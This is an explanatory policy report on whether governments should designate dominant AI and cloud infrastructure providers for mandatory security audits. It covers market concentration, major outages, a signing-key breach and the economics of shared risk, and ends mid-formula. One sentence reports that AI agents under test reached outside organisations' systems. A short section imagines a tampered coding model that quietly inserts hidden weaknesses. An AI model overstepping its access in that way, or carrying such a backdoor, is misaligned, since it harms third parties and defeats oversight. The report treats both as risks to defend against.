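# Designating dominant AI infrastructure providers for mandatory security audits

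## What AI infrastructure providers and designation are

An AI infrastructure provider is a firm that supplies the computing power, cloud services, data centres or access to finished models that other organisations use to build or run artificial intelligence. A hospital that uses an AI tool to summarise patient notes rarely owns the computers that run it. It buys software from one company, which may buy access to a model from a second, which rents its computers from a third. Most such chains end with a few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known in the industry as hyperscalers.

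Designation is a formal decision in which a public authority names a firm, or a class of firms, as critical, which triggers duties for those named. EU and UK law already lets authorities designate technology suppliers that banks depend on. The policy question is whether governments should also designate the dominant AI infrastructure providers and require them to meet security duties and undergo outside audits.

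### The layers of AI supply

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes their supply chain. Nvidia leads in design, followed by AMD and Broadcom. Asian firms, above all TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, do most of the manufacturing, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers. The main segments are oligopolies, because a cutting-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and requires expertise that rivals struggle to copy. Sales are also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

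"AI infrastructure provider" here means a firm that sells a continuing service, such as renting out chips. The term excludes chip makers because they mostly sell goods. Customers can keep using chips they have bought even if the maker's factory stops, but they lose access to rented chips as soon as the provider fails. The distinction is imperfect because Nvidia also maintains software that its chips need every day.

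The chips sit in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and networking that dense computing needs. Roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Hyperscalers build their own sites and also lease space from landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty. Outside investors have stakes in some data centres of xAI, the AI company that SpaceX acquired in 2026. Microsoft gets some of its computing capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it to its own customers. So the company named on a customer's contract may not control the building, and an auditor inspecting the doors and backup power may need a right of access that binds a different company.

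Cloud companies rent out what the data centres hold. Sara Ann Brackett, in an issue brief for the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, lists what an AI developer gets from them:

- processing power, and the software that spreads work across thousands of chips
- storage for training data and for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training (whoever copies them has the model)
- logs, which investigators need after a break-in
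- identity and access controls, which determine who can touch any of this
- the managed environments in which finished models run and answer users

Anyone can pay a published rate per GPU-hour, while large customers negotiate contracts that set a minimum spend and often include extra security and compliance assurances. Besides the three hyperscalers, the main sellers are Oracle, Alibaba in China, and younger firms called neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips. The largest neocloud is CoreWeave.

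Model developers, the top layer, train large models and sell access to them. Some customers connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the volume of text, while others subscribe to a finished product such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX are the leading American developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent in China, and Mistral is prominent in France.

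These layers are better suited to classifying activities than companies, because one company can operate in several. Google helps design its own chips, runs data centres, rents out cloud capacity and trains models. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, both of which have invested in it. Cloud providers also resell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. SpaceX built its data centres for its own models and now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

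### Who is dominant, and by what measure

The usual measure of the cloud market comes from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm that estimates each quarter what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. Its estimates cover rented computing capacity, ready-made platforms for building software, and private clouds hosted for a single customer. In *Cloud Market Share Q3*, Haranas (2026) reports the firm's worldwide figures for July to September 2026, when the market reached $168 billion, 55 percent more than a year before.

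| Provider | Share of cloud spending, Q3 2026 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 26% | 29% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 20% |
| Google | 16% | 13% |
| Oracle | 4% | 3% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | not in the top ten |
| Anthropic | 2% | not in the top ten |
| CoreWeave | 2% | not given |

The three leaders together hold about 61 percent of the market. Their combined share had risen from 61 to 63 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), so the past year reversed that gain. The drop may not mean much, since Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle for profit and some to merge.

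Synergy estimates that AI-specific services make up only around a third of this market, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so identifying who controls AI computing requires looking at the chips.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or some five million H100-equivalents, and nearly four million of those came from its own custom chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners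 Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

These figures are less certain than the cloud shares. Epoch AI estimates them from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its estimate for Google's custom chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Epoch considers the conversion to H100-equivalents most accurate for training models; memory and bandwidth can matter more in other uses.

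Google therefore ranks third in cloud services and first in AI compute. Meta is among the four largest owners of AI compute but does not appear in the cloud table. The rankings differ mainly because Synergy counts revenue from outside customers, whereas Epoch counts chips regardless of how their owners use them. Meta has no cloud division. Google divides its chips between cloud customers, its search and advertising products, and its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, which used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 on Epoch's median estimate (range 1.0 to 2.5 million). Amazon leads the cloud market but ranks lower in AI compute. Much of its cloud lead comes from hosting websites, databases and other ordinary software, which runs on conventional processors that Epoch does not count.

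Renting widens the gap between the revenue and compute rankings because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, not the developer. Anthropic therefore has a visible share of cloud revenue and almost no share of compute. The rankings' dates are also nine months apart, in a market that grew by half in a year. Company accounts do not reliably reproduce either ranking. Google Cloud's reported revenue of $30.7 billion would be about 18 percent of the market, two percentage points above Synergy's figure, partly because it includes sales of Google's chips to other data-centre operators.

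GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, citing a report from Oxford University, reports that American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. By that count, Chinese firms run close to a third of the hubs, though they have a twentieth of the compute.

A regulator trying to protect customers of AI services should probably start from cloud revenue, since it shows where outside customers run their workloads. Compute ownership is a better guide for a regulator worried about who could train the most powerful models, but it is still a rough one because the leading laboratories do not control most AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

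### How designation differs from a general rule

A general rule binds every firm that fits its description, and no official has to decide that a particular firm is important. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 and enforced from 2027, will require manufacturers of digital products to build in security features and give people a way to report flaws.

Designation adds that decision. An authority collects evidence about a firm, normally hears its objections, and then names it. The firm's duties start from that point, while a smaller rival that sells the same service carries on as before. This lets a government demand a great deal of three or four companies without imposing the same costs on a start-up with one data centre. It can also weigh things that no simple description captures, such as how quickly customers could move elsewhere. But designation is slow and open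 to dispute, because officials have to gather the evidence and the firm can contest the decision. The list also goes out of date. SpaceX and Anthropic both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, so a list from the previous autumn that relied on such a ranking would contain neither. Legislators sometimes compromise by writing a numerical threshold into the law, so that any firm above it is presumed to be critical unless it can show otherwise.

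An authority also has to choose whether to designate a firm or a service. If it designates a firm, the duties can in principle reach the whole company, so designating Amazon could cover its retail business as well as its cloud business. If it designates a service, such as the rental of AI chips to outside customers, the duties apply only to that service. This suits a company like Google, which uses much of its hardware itself, but it invites disputes about systems that several services share, such as a login system that protects both the cloud and advertising businesses.

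Naming a whole sector is different from the other two acts, though people often confuse them. The EU's NIS2 Directive lists 18 critical sectors and attaches cybersecurity obligations to organisations within them. In the United States, a government can declare an industry critical infrastructure without imposing a duty on any company in it. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline that AI "is now critical infrastructure" whether anyone has new obligations.

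### Audits, certificates, examinations and tests

Four kinds of check come up constantly in this debate, and much confusion follows from treating them as one.

In an **audit**, someone outside the company checks it against a stated standard and records the findings. For example, the auditor might sample employees who left last year and check whether the company cancelled their access on time.

**Certification** is a formal statement by an outside body that a firm met a standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security management, within a stated scope. It is usually based on an audit, but customers tend to see the certificate and not the audit's findings.

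In a **supervisory examination**, the regulator does the checking itself and has legal power to demand documents, interviews and access. It can look beyond a published checklist.

A **penetration test** is an authorised attack in which skilled testers try to break into a system and report how far they got. If they fail, there may still be a way in that they did not find in the time available.

A firm can hold a certificate and still fail a penetration test, because a standard may require only that a procedure exist, while the testers check whether it works. When a politician proposes "mandatory audits" for AI infrastructure, the useful questions are which of the four they mean and whether anyone outside the firm will read the result.

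### The positions

Large cloud companies already undergo certification, mainly because customers ask for it, but they mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public about their flaws. The Atlantic Council brief found that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws they can fix without customer action. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would publish identifiers for critical vulnerabilities in their clouds, but they decide which ones are critical. Brackett concludes that voluntary efforts remain fragmented, and that even the companies building the most consequential AI systems cannot demand transparency from their infrastructure providers. That last claim may be a little strong, since big customers negotiate assurances, though a contractual assurance is not the same as seeing the flaws. She proposes mandatory disclosure, which a government could impose with or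 without designation.

Supporters of mandatory designation argue that so many users now depend on so few providers that private contracts no longer protect the public, and that only a regulator with legal powers can inspect firms of this size. Advocates of voluntary standards share much of this concern but think that industry bodies can update technical requirements faster than legislatures, and that compulsory audits turn security into paperwork. Others prefer competition policy. They argue that if the problem is that customers cannot leave, governments should make switching cheaper or block the mergers and exclusive deals that concentrate the market, and they warn that designation may protect the designated firms from competition. Those who want no special rules reply that the hyperscalers protect data better than most of their customers could, that general cybersecurity and contract law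 already applies to them, and that a burden on American providers would help foreign ones. The case for treating these firms differently from other large suppliers depends heavily on how far the damage spreads when one of them fails.

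## How one provider's failure or breach reaches many users

A failure or breach at an AI infrastructure provider can affect its users in three main ways. The service can stop, an intruder can break into the login or management systems that all customers share, or someone can steal or alter a model that the provider hosts for another company. Outages are frequent and well documented. Breaches of shared systems are harder for outsiders to detect, and the evidence on hosted models consists mostly of weaknesses that researchers have found.

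### Loss of service

Amazon Web Services (AWS) began to fail in Northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and took about fourteen and a half hours to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the outage to one empty entry in the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up one another's addresses. The entry was for DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services depend on.

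The fault was in the software that keeps such entries current. One program wrote plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, each at a separate site, applied them. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a newer plan with an old one, because its initial check that its plan was the more recent was by then out of date. Another copy was deleting plans many versions old, so it deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the database with it. AWS had put the copies at separate sites so that a local failure could stop only one of them, but this did not help because all three followed the same flawed procedure.

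Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in under three hours. Most of the outage came afterwards. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew a record for each server every few minutes, and the records lapsed while the database was out of reach. When the database came back, the system fell behind trying to renew them all and stalled. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers worked cautiously until restarts cleared the queue. Meanwhile, customers could not start new virtual machines, the software-defined computers they rent. A backlog of network settings then caused working equipment to fail automatic health checks, which took it out of service.

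Virtual machines that were already running carried on, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could use them. But for about an hour and a half, customers of AWS's data warehouse in every region could not run queries with one common kind of login, because the product looked up user groups in Virginia. The messaging app Signal stopped for hours, and Amazon's own video and music streaming also failed, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS gave no estimate of what its customers lost.

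Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 followed a similar pattern and lasted almost 24 hours. In July, Microsoft had begun releasing a software fix with a defect that had no visible effect for more than three months. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect was exposed only when three ordinary conditions coincided: some servers were offline for maintenance, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateways that serve Exchange email, and North American use was at its peak. As servers froze, the system passed their traffic to the remaining ones, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers in North America did not respond (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*).

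According to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*, British police forces could not receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase halted. AI products also depend on these providers' services. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the connectors that let their assistants read Microsoft mail and calendars, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

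Physical damage spreads less widely than software failures but lasts longer. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into at least three zones within 100 kilometres of each other, with separate power and cooling, so that the region can survive the loss of one. The strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists disruption at Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, at two payments firms and at the ride-hailing company Careem. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, contrasts this local disruption with the global outages caused by earlier software failures at AWS.

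The disruption lasted for months. At the end of April, the AWS status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Bahrain lost a second zone that month, and the whole region became unavailable. In September, AWS said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones (The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that data customers had kept only there is permanently lost. Most Bahrain customers had moved out of the region before April, as AWS advised.

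An audit would not have stopped the drones, since AWS's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders. But an auditor could have asked beforehand what would happen if two zones failed together, and how many customers kept their only copy of some data in one of those zones.

In all these cases the provider bears only part of the loss. AWS waived a month's charges for affected customers in the Gulf, which Network World's *Amazon waives entire month's AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) calls highly unusual. The waiver covers the price of the service, but not the fares a ride-hailing company missed or the income of drivers who could not work. The ratings firm Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses from the Microsoft outage at $300 million to $500 million, as Financial Express reported, but that excludes uninsured losses. The outage also affected people who have no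 contract with Microsoft, such as patients waiting for prescriptions.

### Breach of shared identity or management systems

When a user logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a piece of digitally signed data that other services accept as proof of who the user is. Those services check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who obtains the signing key can therefore make valid tokens for other people, so a single leaked key puts at risk every account on the services that accept it.

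The best-known case is the 2023 breach of Microsoft's Exchange Online email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that studied major intrusions, reported on it in 2024. Hackers linked to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, business and government email also accepted tokens signed with that key. Starting in May 2023, the hackers read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They compromised the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

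The State Department reported the intrusion in June, after its staff noticed odd activity in detailed logs. Those logs came only with a more expensive licence, so customers on cheaper plans had little chance of seeing the same thing. The board called the intrusion preventable, and Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had got the key. The people and agencies whose mail the hackers read bore the loss. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but they may never learn of a breach like this one unless the provider tells them.

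Microsoft has since given more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge. Cloud companies have only partly adopted the board's advice to disclose flaws even when customers don't need to act. The government dissolved the board in early 2025. Its inquiry had depended on voluntary cooperation, and the Atlantic Council brief recommends that Congress revive the board with subpoena power and enough staff. The brief also cites Oracle's handling of a 2025 security incident as evidence that providers can refuse to acknowledge incidents when no law requires them to.

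Management systems, the tools that start, stop and reconfigure customers' machines, carry a similar risk. An intruder who controls them can do whatever a customer's own administrator can. During the October 2025 outage, some customers got errors when they tried to log in to AWS's management console for regions far from Virginia. An attacker inside a system shared that widely might affect customers across the same area. In 2026, AI agents under test also reached the systems of outside organisations, so an AI company's computers can be the source of an intrusion as well as its target.

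### Theft or tampering with hosted models

A developer that rents computing power has to put its model weights on the provider's machines. Many providers use multi-tenancy, in which several customers share the same physical machines and software keeps them apart. Providers often separate customers with containers, packages in which a program runs and is supposed to see only its own files.

In July 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia software that lets containers use AI chips. Code inside a container could break out and take control of the machine running it. Without stealing a password, an attacker could rent space like any other customer, run a malicious container, and read or change anything else on that machine, including another company's model. Cloud companies generally use the same Nvidia software, so the flaw affected customers whichever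 provider they had chosen, according to the Atlantic Council brief.

If an attacker copies a model's weights, the developer loses first, because a competitor or a foreign government now has a model that may have cost a fortune to train. The thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Any resulting harm, such as a cyberattack that the developer's service would have refused to assist, falls on people who have no contract with the developer or the cloud company. That's why researchers grade weight security by how strong an attacker it could stop.

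Tampering is harder to notice, since an altered model may still answer almost every request correctly. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a weakness in one widely used model can spread through the software that others build on it. Code is the clearest example. ARI cites a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of professional developers said they use AI tools daily, and GitHub's claim that its Copilot assistant writes 46 percent of code on average. If an attacker altered a popular coding model so that it sometimes wrote code with a hidden weakness, that weakness would end up in many companies' products. It would remain there after the provider repaired the model, and the companies would have to search their code line by line to find it.

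This is still an inference about what could happen. The Nvidia flaw was real, but a flaw reported by researchers is far from an altered model in wide use. ARI is also campaigning for designation, and GitHub has a product to sell. The Atlantic Council brief adds that customers short of chips may accept weaker security from newer AI clouds, which may lack the hyperscalers' experienced security teams. It gives no figures for either claim.

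### Common-mode failure: a worked example

In engineering, a common-mode failure is a single fault that disables many users at once because they share a component. Such failures matter even when the shared component is at least as reliable as the alternatives.

Suppose ten banks each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any given day. In one case, each bank has its own supplier, and the suppliers fail independently. In the other, all ten use the same supplier, which has the same 0.1 percent chance of failing, and all ten banks fail when it does.

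Suppose ten banks each rely on a supplier that has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day, and a bank fails when its supplier does. If the banks use separate suppliers that fail independently, the chance that five particular banks fail on the same day is 0.001⁵, or one in a quadrillion. There are 252 ways to choose five banks from ten, so the chance that some five fail together is about 252 × 0.001⁵, or 2.5 in 10 trillion. If all ten banks share one supplier, the chance that they all fail together is 0.1 percent.

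| On a given day | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least one bank fails | about 1% | 0.1% |
| At least two fail | about 0.0045% | 0.1% |
| At least five fail | about 2.5 in 10 trillion | 0.1% |
| All ten fail | practically zero | 0.1% |

Each of the ten banks has the same risk of failure whether they use separate suppliers or share one, and the average number of bank failures is about 3.7 a year either way. With separate suppliers, some bank is down on three or four days a year, but two banks fail on the same day only about once in 60 years. With a shared supplier, failures occur on fewer days, but all ten banks fail together about once every three years.

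Real suppliers are never fully independent, so 2.5 in 10 trillion is far too optimistic a forecast. Two cloud companies may rely on the same Nvidia software or the same power grid, for example. The direction of the comparison still holds, because a shared supplier adds a common cause of failure to any that already exist.

### Why nobody in the contract pays for the shared risk

Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing service on any given day, and a day without service costs the bank itself $1 million. Each bank's expected loss is $1,000 a day, whether or not the other nine use the same supplier. If an independent supplier charged even slightly more, a bank would have no financial reason to switch. It might also prefer to stay because an outage it suffered alone would send its customers to rivals and leave it to explain the failure, whereas in an outage that hit every bank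 it could blame the shared supplier.

When one bank is down, people can pay with another bank's card or borrow from a friend, but when ten banks that rely on the same provider are all down, shops cannot take payments and wages do not arrive. Suppose such a day costs the public $1 billion on top of the banks' own losses, and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening on any given day. The public's expected loss is then $1 million a day. If the provider could run the banks on separate systems, so that they would not all fail together, for an extra $2,000 a day in total, the public would gain far more than the change cost. But no bank's own risk would fall, so no bank would pay its $200 share, and the provider would have no buyer for the improvement.

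The provider does have an incentive to fail less often. If it halved the chance of failure, each bank would save $500 a day, so the ten would pay up to $5,000 a day for the improvement. The public would save a further $500,000 a day, but that saving appears in nobody's budget. In this example, customers therefore give the provider only about a hundredth of the incentive that the total harm would justify. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and such costs are the main economic argument for public duties on providers.

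The figures are invented, and the gap between private and public losses could be much smaller. Providers also care about their reputation. After its October 2025 outage, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the problem, without waiting for a regulator. But a damaged reputation hurts a provider less when customers can't easily leave because moving takes months.

An audit could lower the provider's 0.1 percent failure rate, but it would not address ten banks' shared dependence on that provider unless the auditor also checked whether customers could keep running elsewhere.

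### Are large clouds safer than the alternative?

The main objection to the comparison above is that it assumes a bank's own system would be as reliable as Amazon's, when most organisations could not match a hyperscaler's security staff, spare capacity or speed in fixing flaws. A cloud company can fix a weakness for all its customers in one operation, while ten thousand companies running their own servers would each have to install the fix, and some never would.

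Failures in self-run systems can also spread. On 16 November 2026, a software bug in JPMorgan Chase's own systems slowed its transactions and delayed transfers at other banks that deal with it, as Jagran Josh's *US Bank Outage 2026* describes. The Gulf strikes are partly an argument for the cloud, because a company with a single server room in Bahrain would have had no backup site if a drone had hit it, whereas AWS could offer its customers capacity in other countries.

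Systematic evidence is harder to find because cloud outages make headlines, while most companies keep their own failures private. Financial Express cites a tracker from the software company Control Plane that has recorded 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare since the start of 2020. Eighteen of them came between January and 10 November 2026, up from an average of about seven a year before 2026. But the clouds have also grown enormously since 2020, and the tracker has no matching count for companies that run their own machines.

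Suppose, though, that the objection is right and the shared provider really is more reliable. How much more reliable it would have to be depends on how the harm grows with the number of banks that fail together:

- If ten failures at once do exactly ten times the harm of one, any improvement in reliability makes the shared provider the better choice.
- If harm grows with the square of the number, so that ten failures at once do a hundred times the harm of one, the shared provider has to fail about a tenth as often as the separate suppliers just to break even.
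- If the real danger is that payments stop once five banks are down, it would have to be about four billion times more reliable, which nobody claims.

For many uses, the harm from a shared failure probably just adds up. A hundred small firms that lose their AI writing assistant for an afternoon are about a hundred times as badly off as one. Payments, hospitals and emergency services are different, because people cope with one failure by turning to another service that is still working.

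Deliberate attacks weaken the objection further. Having more customers in a building does not make a power cut more likely, but a spy has more reason to break into a system that holds the email of 500 officials than into one that holds a single office's. Large providers therefore need better security than their customers would need on their own just to face the same risk of a breach. The hyperscalers may well manage that, although the theft of Microsoft's signing key shows that size does not guarantee it. The objection is less convincing for a three-year-old company renting out AI chips, which can have important customers long before it has a mature security team.

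## How cloud and AI providers differ from physical monopolies

Governments have supervised electricity, gas and water networks for more than a century, and many proposals to audit AI infrastructure providers borrow from that experience. The traditional reason for supervising a power grid is that it is a natural monopoly. Cloud companies are large and hard for customers to leave, but the evidence that they are natural monopolies is weak. Whether they are affects who would pay for an audit and how far competition could substitute for one.

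### What makes a monopoly natural

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply everything its customers want more cheaply than several firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, the condition is

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

for every way of dividing the total between two firms, and likewise among three or more.

The wires of a local power grid meet this condition easily. In a town of 20,000 homes, the cables might cost $10 million a year to own and maintain, and each home might add $100 a year for its connection and billing. One company could serve the town for $12 million a year, or $600 a home. If two companies each won half the homes on every street, each would need its own cables everywhere, and the total would rise to $22 million, or $1,100 a home. Serving an extra home would cost either company only $100, so each would keep cutting its price to win more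 homes until one went bankrupt. Governments therefore usually license one company for an area and control its price.

The argument applies to the electricity grid but not to the whole industry. In Britain and much of the United States, power stations compete to sell electricity over the same grid.

The condition is also easy to satisfy, since a saving of one dollar is enough. A lone supplier can raise its prices, so policymakers have to weigh that risk against the cost that rivals would duplicate. In the invented town, the cables make up five-sixths of the total cost, so duplicating them would be very wasteful.

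### Data centres, GPU clouds and model training

Carpinelli and colleagues divide a cloud company's costs into the software that lets customers rent machines, security and monitoring, electricity and other running costs, and physical investment in buildings, cooling and chips. The software resembles the cables in the street, because it costs about the same for ten million customers as for one million, and every rival has to write its own. Physical investment, which matters most, grows with capacity, because a company that wants to rent out twice as many chips has to buy about twice as many. When a site reaches the limit of its power supply, the company builds another, and a rival could build that one at a similar cost.

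Suppose the software and central security teams cost $10 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, the world cloud market is worth about $670 billion a year, so each extra company that duplicated this cost would add about 1.5 percent to the total, and having four companies instead of one would add about 4.5 percent. For comparison, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority calculated in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that prices 5 percent above the competitive level would cost British customers around £500 million a year. On these numbers, one firm would be cheaper to run than four, but customers would still be better off with four if competition kept prices down by 5 percent.

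The CMA did find, though, that larger cloud providers have lower average costs than smaller ones. Much of the spending on data centres, networks and servers is also a sunk cost, meaning that a company can't recover it if it leaves the market. This discourages entry because a newcomer that fails loses much of its investment, and the established firms' large investment plans make failure more likely. Customers also prefer a provider with a wide range of services. These conditions point to an oligopoly, a market with room for a few large firms.

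The market for renting out AI chips is easier to enter, because a company can start with a handful of large customers and a short list of services. CoreWeave and SpaceX both run large numbers of chips and have reached Synergy's list of leading providers. But the CMA concluded that customers cannot substitute AI chips for ordinary cloud computing, and that the buyers of chip capacity are mostly a small number of model developers. A bank that wants to move its databases therefore gains little from CoreWeave's arrival. Anthropic, also new to the list, rents its computers largely from Amazon and Google, so its growth adds to their business.

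Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, looks more like building a grid. The developer pays for training once, and each additional user adds only the cost of answering their requests. If one model served the whole world, rivals would not have to spend money training their own. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI markets work this way. He added that a system with more users collects more data, which improves it and attracts more users.

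The main evidence against Narechania's description of AI as a natural monopoly is that several developers train competing models at the same time. A second training run may produce a better model, so the duplicate spending isn't wasted as it would be on a second set of cables carrying the same electricity. Models also become outdated quickly, and developers soon have to pay for successors, which gives rivals regular chances to catch up. Developers publish so little about their finances that outsiders can't tell how costs divide between training models and serving customers. If training costs grow faster than revenue for long enough, fewer companies will be able to pay for training, and Narechania's description would fit better than it does now.

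### How concentrated the cloud market is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in percent. Squaring gives large firms more weight. The index is 10,000 for a market with a single firm and 1,000 for a market with ten equal firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value.

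With Synergy's worldwide shares for the third quarter of 2026, the eight firms named earlier contribute

26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² = 1,342.

The five largest firms hold 76 percent of the market. Their shares contribute 1,325 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, down from 1,435 a year earlier, mostly because Amazon lost share. The remaining firms can add at most 72 points if none has more than 3 percent of the market.

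The result depends heavily on how one defines the market. The CMA looked only at Britain and the European Economic Area, and it separated rented processing, storage and networking (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) from ready-made platforms for building software (platform as a service, or PaaS). It published market shares as ranges, so the index is also a range.

| Market | Shares of the leading firms | Index from those firms alone |
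|---|---|---|
| A local power grid | 100% | 10,000 |
| All cloud infrastructure, world, Q3 2026 | 26%, 19%, 16% and five smaller | 1,342 |
| IaaS, UK and EEA, 2024 | Microsoft and AWS 30–40% each, Google 5–10% | 1,825 to 3,300 |
| PaaS, UK and EEA, 2024 | Microsoft 20–30%, AWS 10–20%, Google 5–10% | 525 to 1,400 |

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800. The European market for basic cloud infrastructure is above that threshold, while the world market is below it. Even the highest figure for the cloud corresponds to about three firms of equal size, whereas a household connected to a grid is served by one.

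The market concentration index of 1,342 reflects the choice open to a new customer. A company that has already built its systems on AWS has far less choice. For a hospital that would need two years to move, the index for next month is close to 10,000, the value for a monopoly.

### The grid and the cloud side by side

| | Local power grid | Cloud or AI infrastructure provider |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | One licensed area | Many countries, with some systems common to all |
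| Captive customers | A home has no other wires to choose | Customers may leave, but few do |
| Technical change | Equipment lasts for decades | Software changes constantly, and new chips arrive every year or two |
| Product | The same voltage and frequency for everyone | More than 200 services at AWS alone |
| Sharing | Customers share wires but cannot reach each other's equipment through them | Customers run their own code on shared machines |
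| Cross-border supply | Limited to links between neighbouring grids | Routine |
| Prices | A regulator approves them | The provider publishes or negotiates them |

An auditor of a grid can list the substations in the licensed area and visit a sample. Inspecting a cloud company's buildings in the same way would miss much of the risk, because a failure in one region can affect customers in others, as the October 2025 failure in Virginia did when it interrupted logins elsewhere. An audit for British customers may therefore have to cover software that engineers in the United States write and operate. The legal entity that a government can reach may be in a third country. When the UK Treasury named four cloud companies as critical to finance in 2026, the list included Microsoft Ireland Operations and the European arms of AWS and Google, according to the trade publication Verdict.

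Households can't change their grid, so a regulator has to act on what an audit finds. Cloud customers can change providers, but while so few do, publishing the findings seems unlikely to be enough without action by a regulator. Publication could still influence new customers and large ones negotiating a renewal.

An electrical transformer that passed inspection last year is probably in the same condition today, but a cloud provider may have changed its login software hundreds of times since its last audit. Even a careful check of the running service would probably have missed the dormant defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage. Audit findings can stay valid longer if auditors examine how the provider tests changes, releases them in stages and reverses them when something breaks.

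Cloud and AI providers are harder to compare than grid companies because their products vary more. Grid companies do similar things with similar equipment, so auditors can use one checklist for all of them and easily spot a weak performer. The CMA found that differences in features and interfaces make cloud services harder for customers to compare, and auditors would face the same difficulty. They would need a separate method for each large provider, and a clean report on one service would be little evidence that the provider's other services were secure.

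Multi-tenancy, in which customers share the same machines, has no real equivalent on a power grid, since a household can't use its electricity connection to read its neighbour's mail. Cloud audits also need to test the barriers that keep customers apart, and a test that breaks through one could expose customers' data. This is one reason a provider can't let every customer send its own inspectors. A regulator, or one auditor working for many customers, could test the barriers once under strict rules.

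The biggest financial difference lies in prices. An American state regulator typically lets a utility collect

revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × value of its assets.

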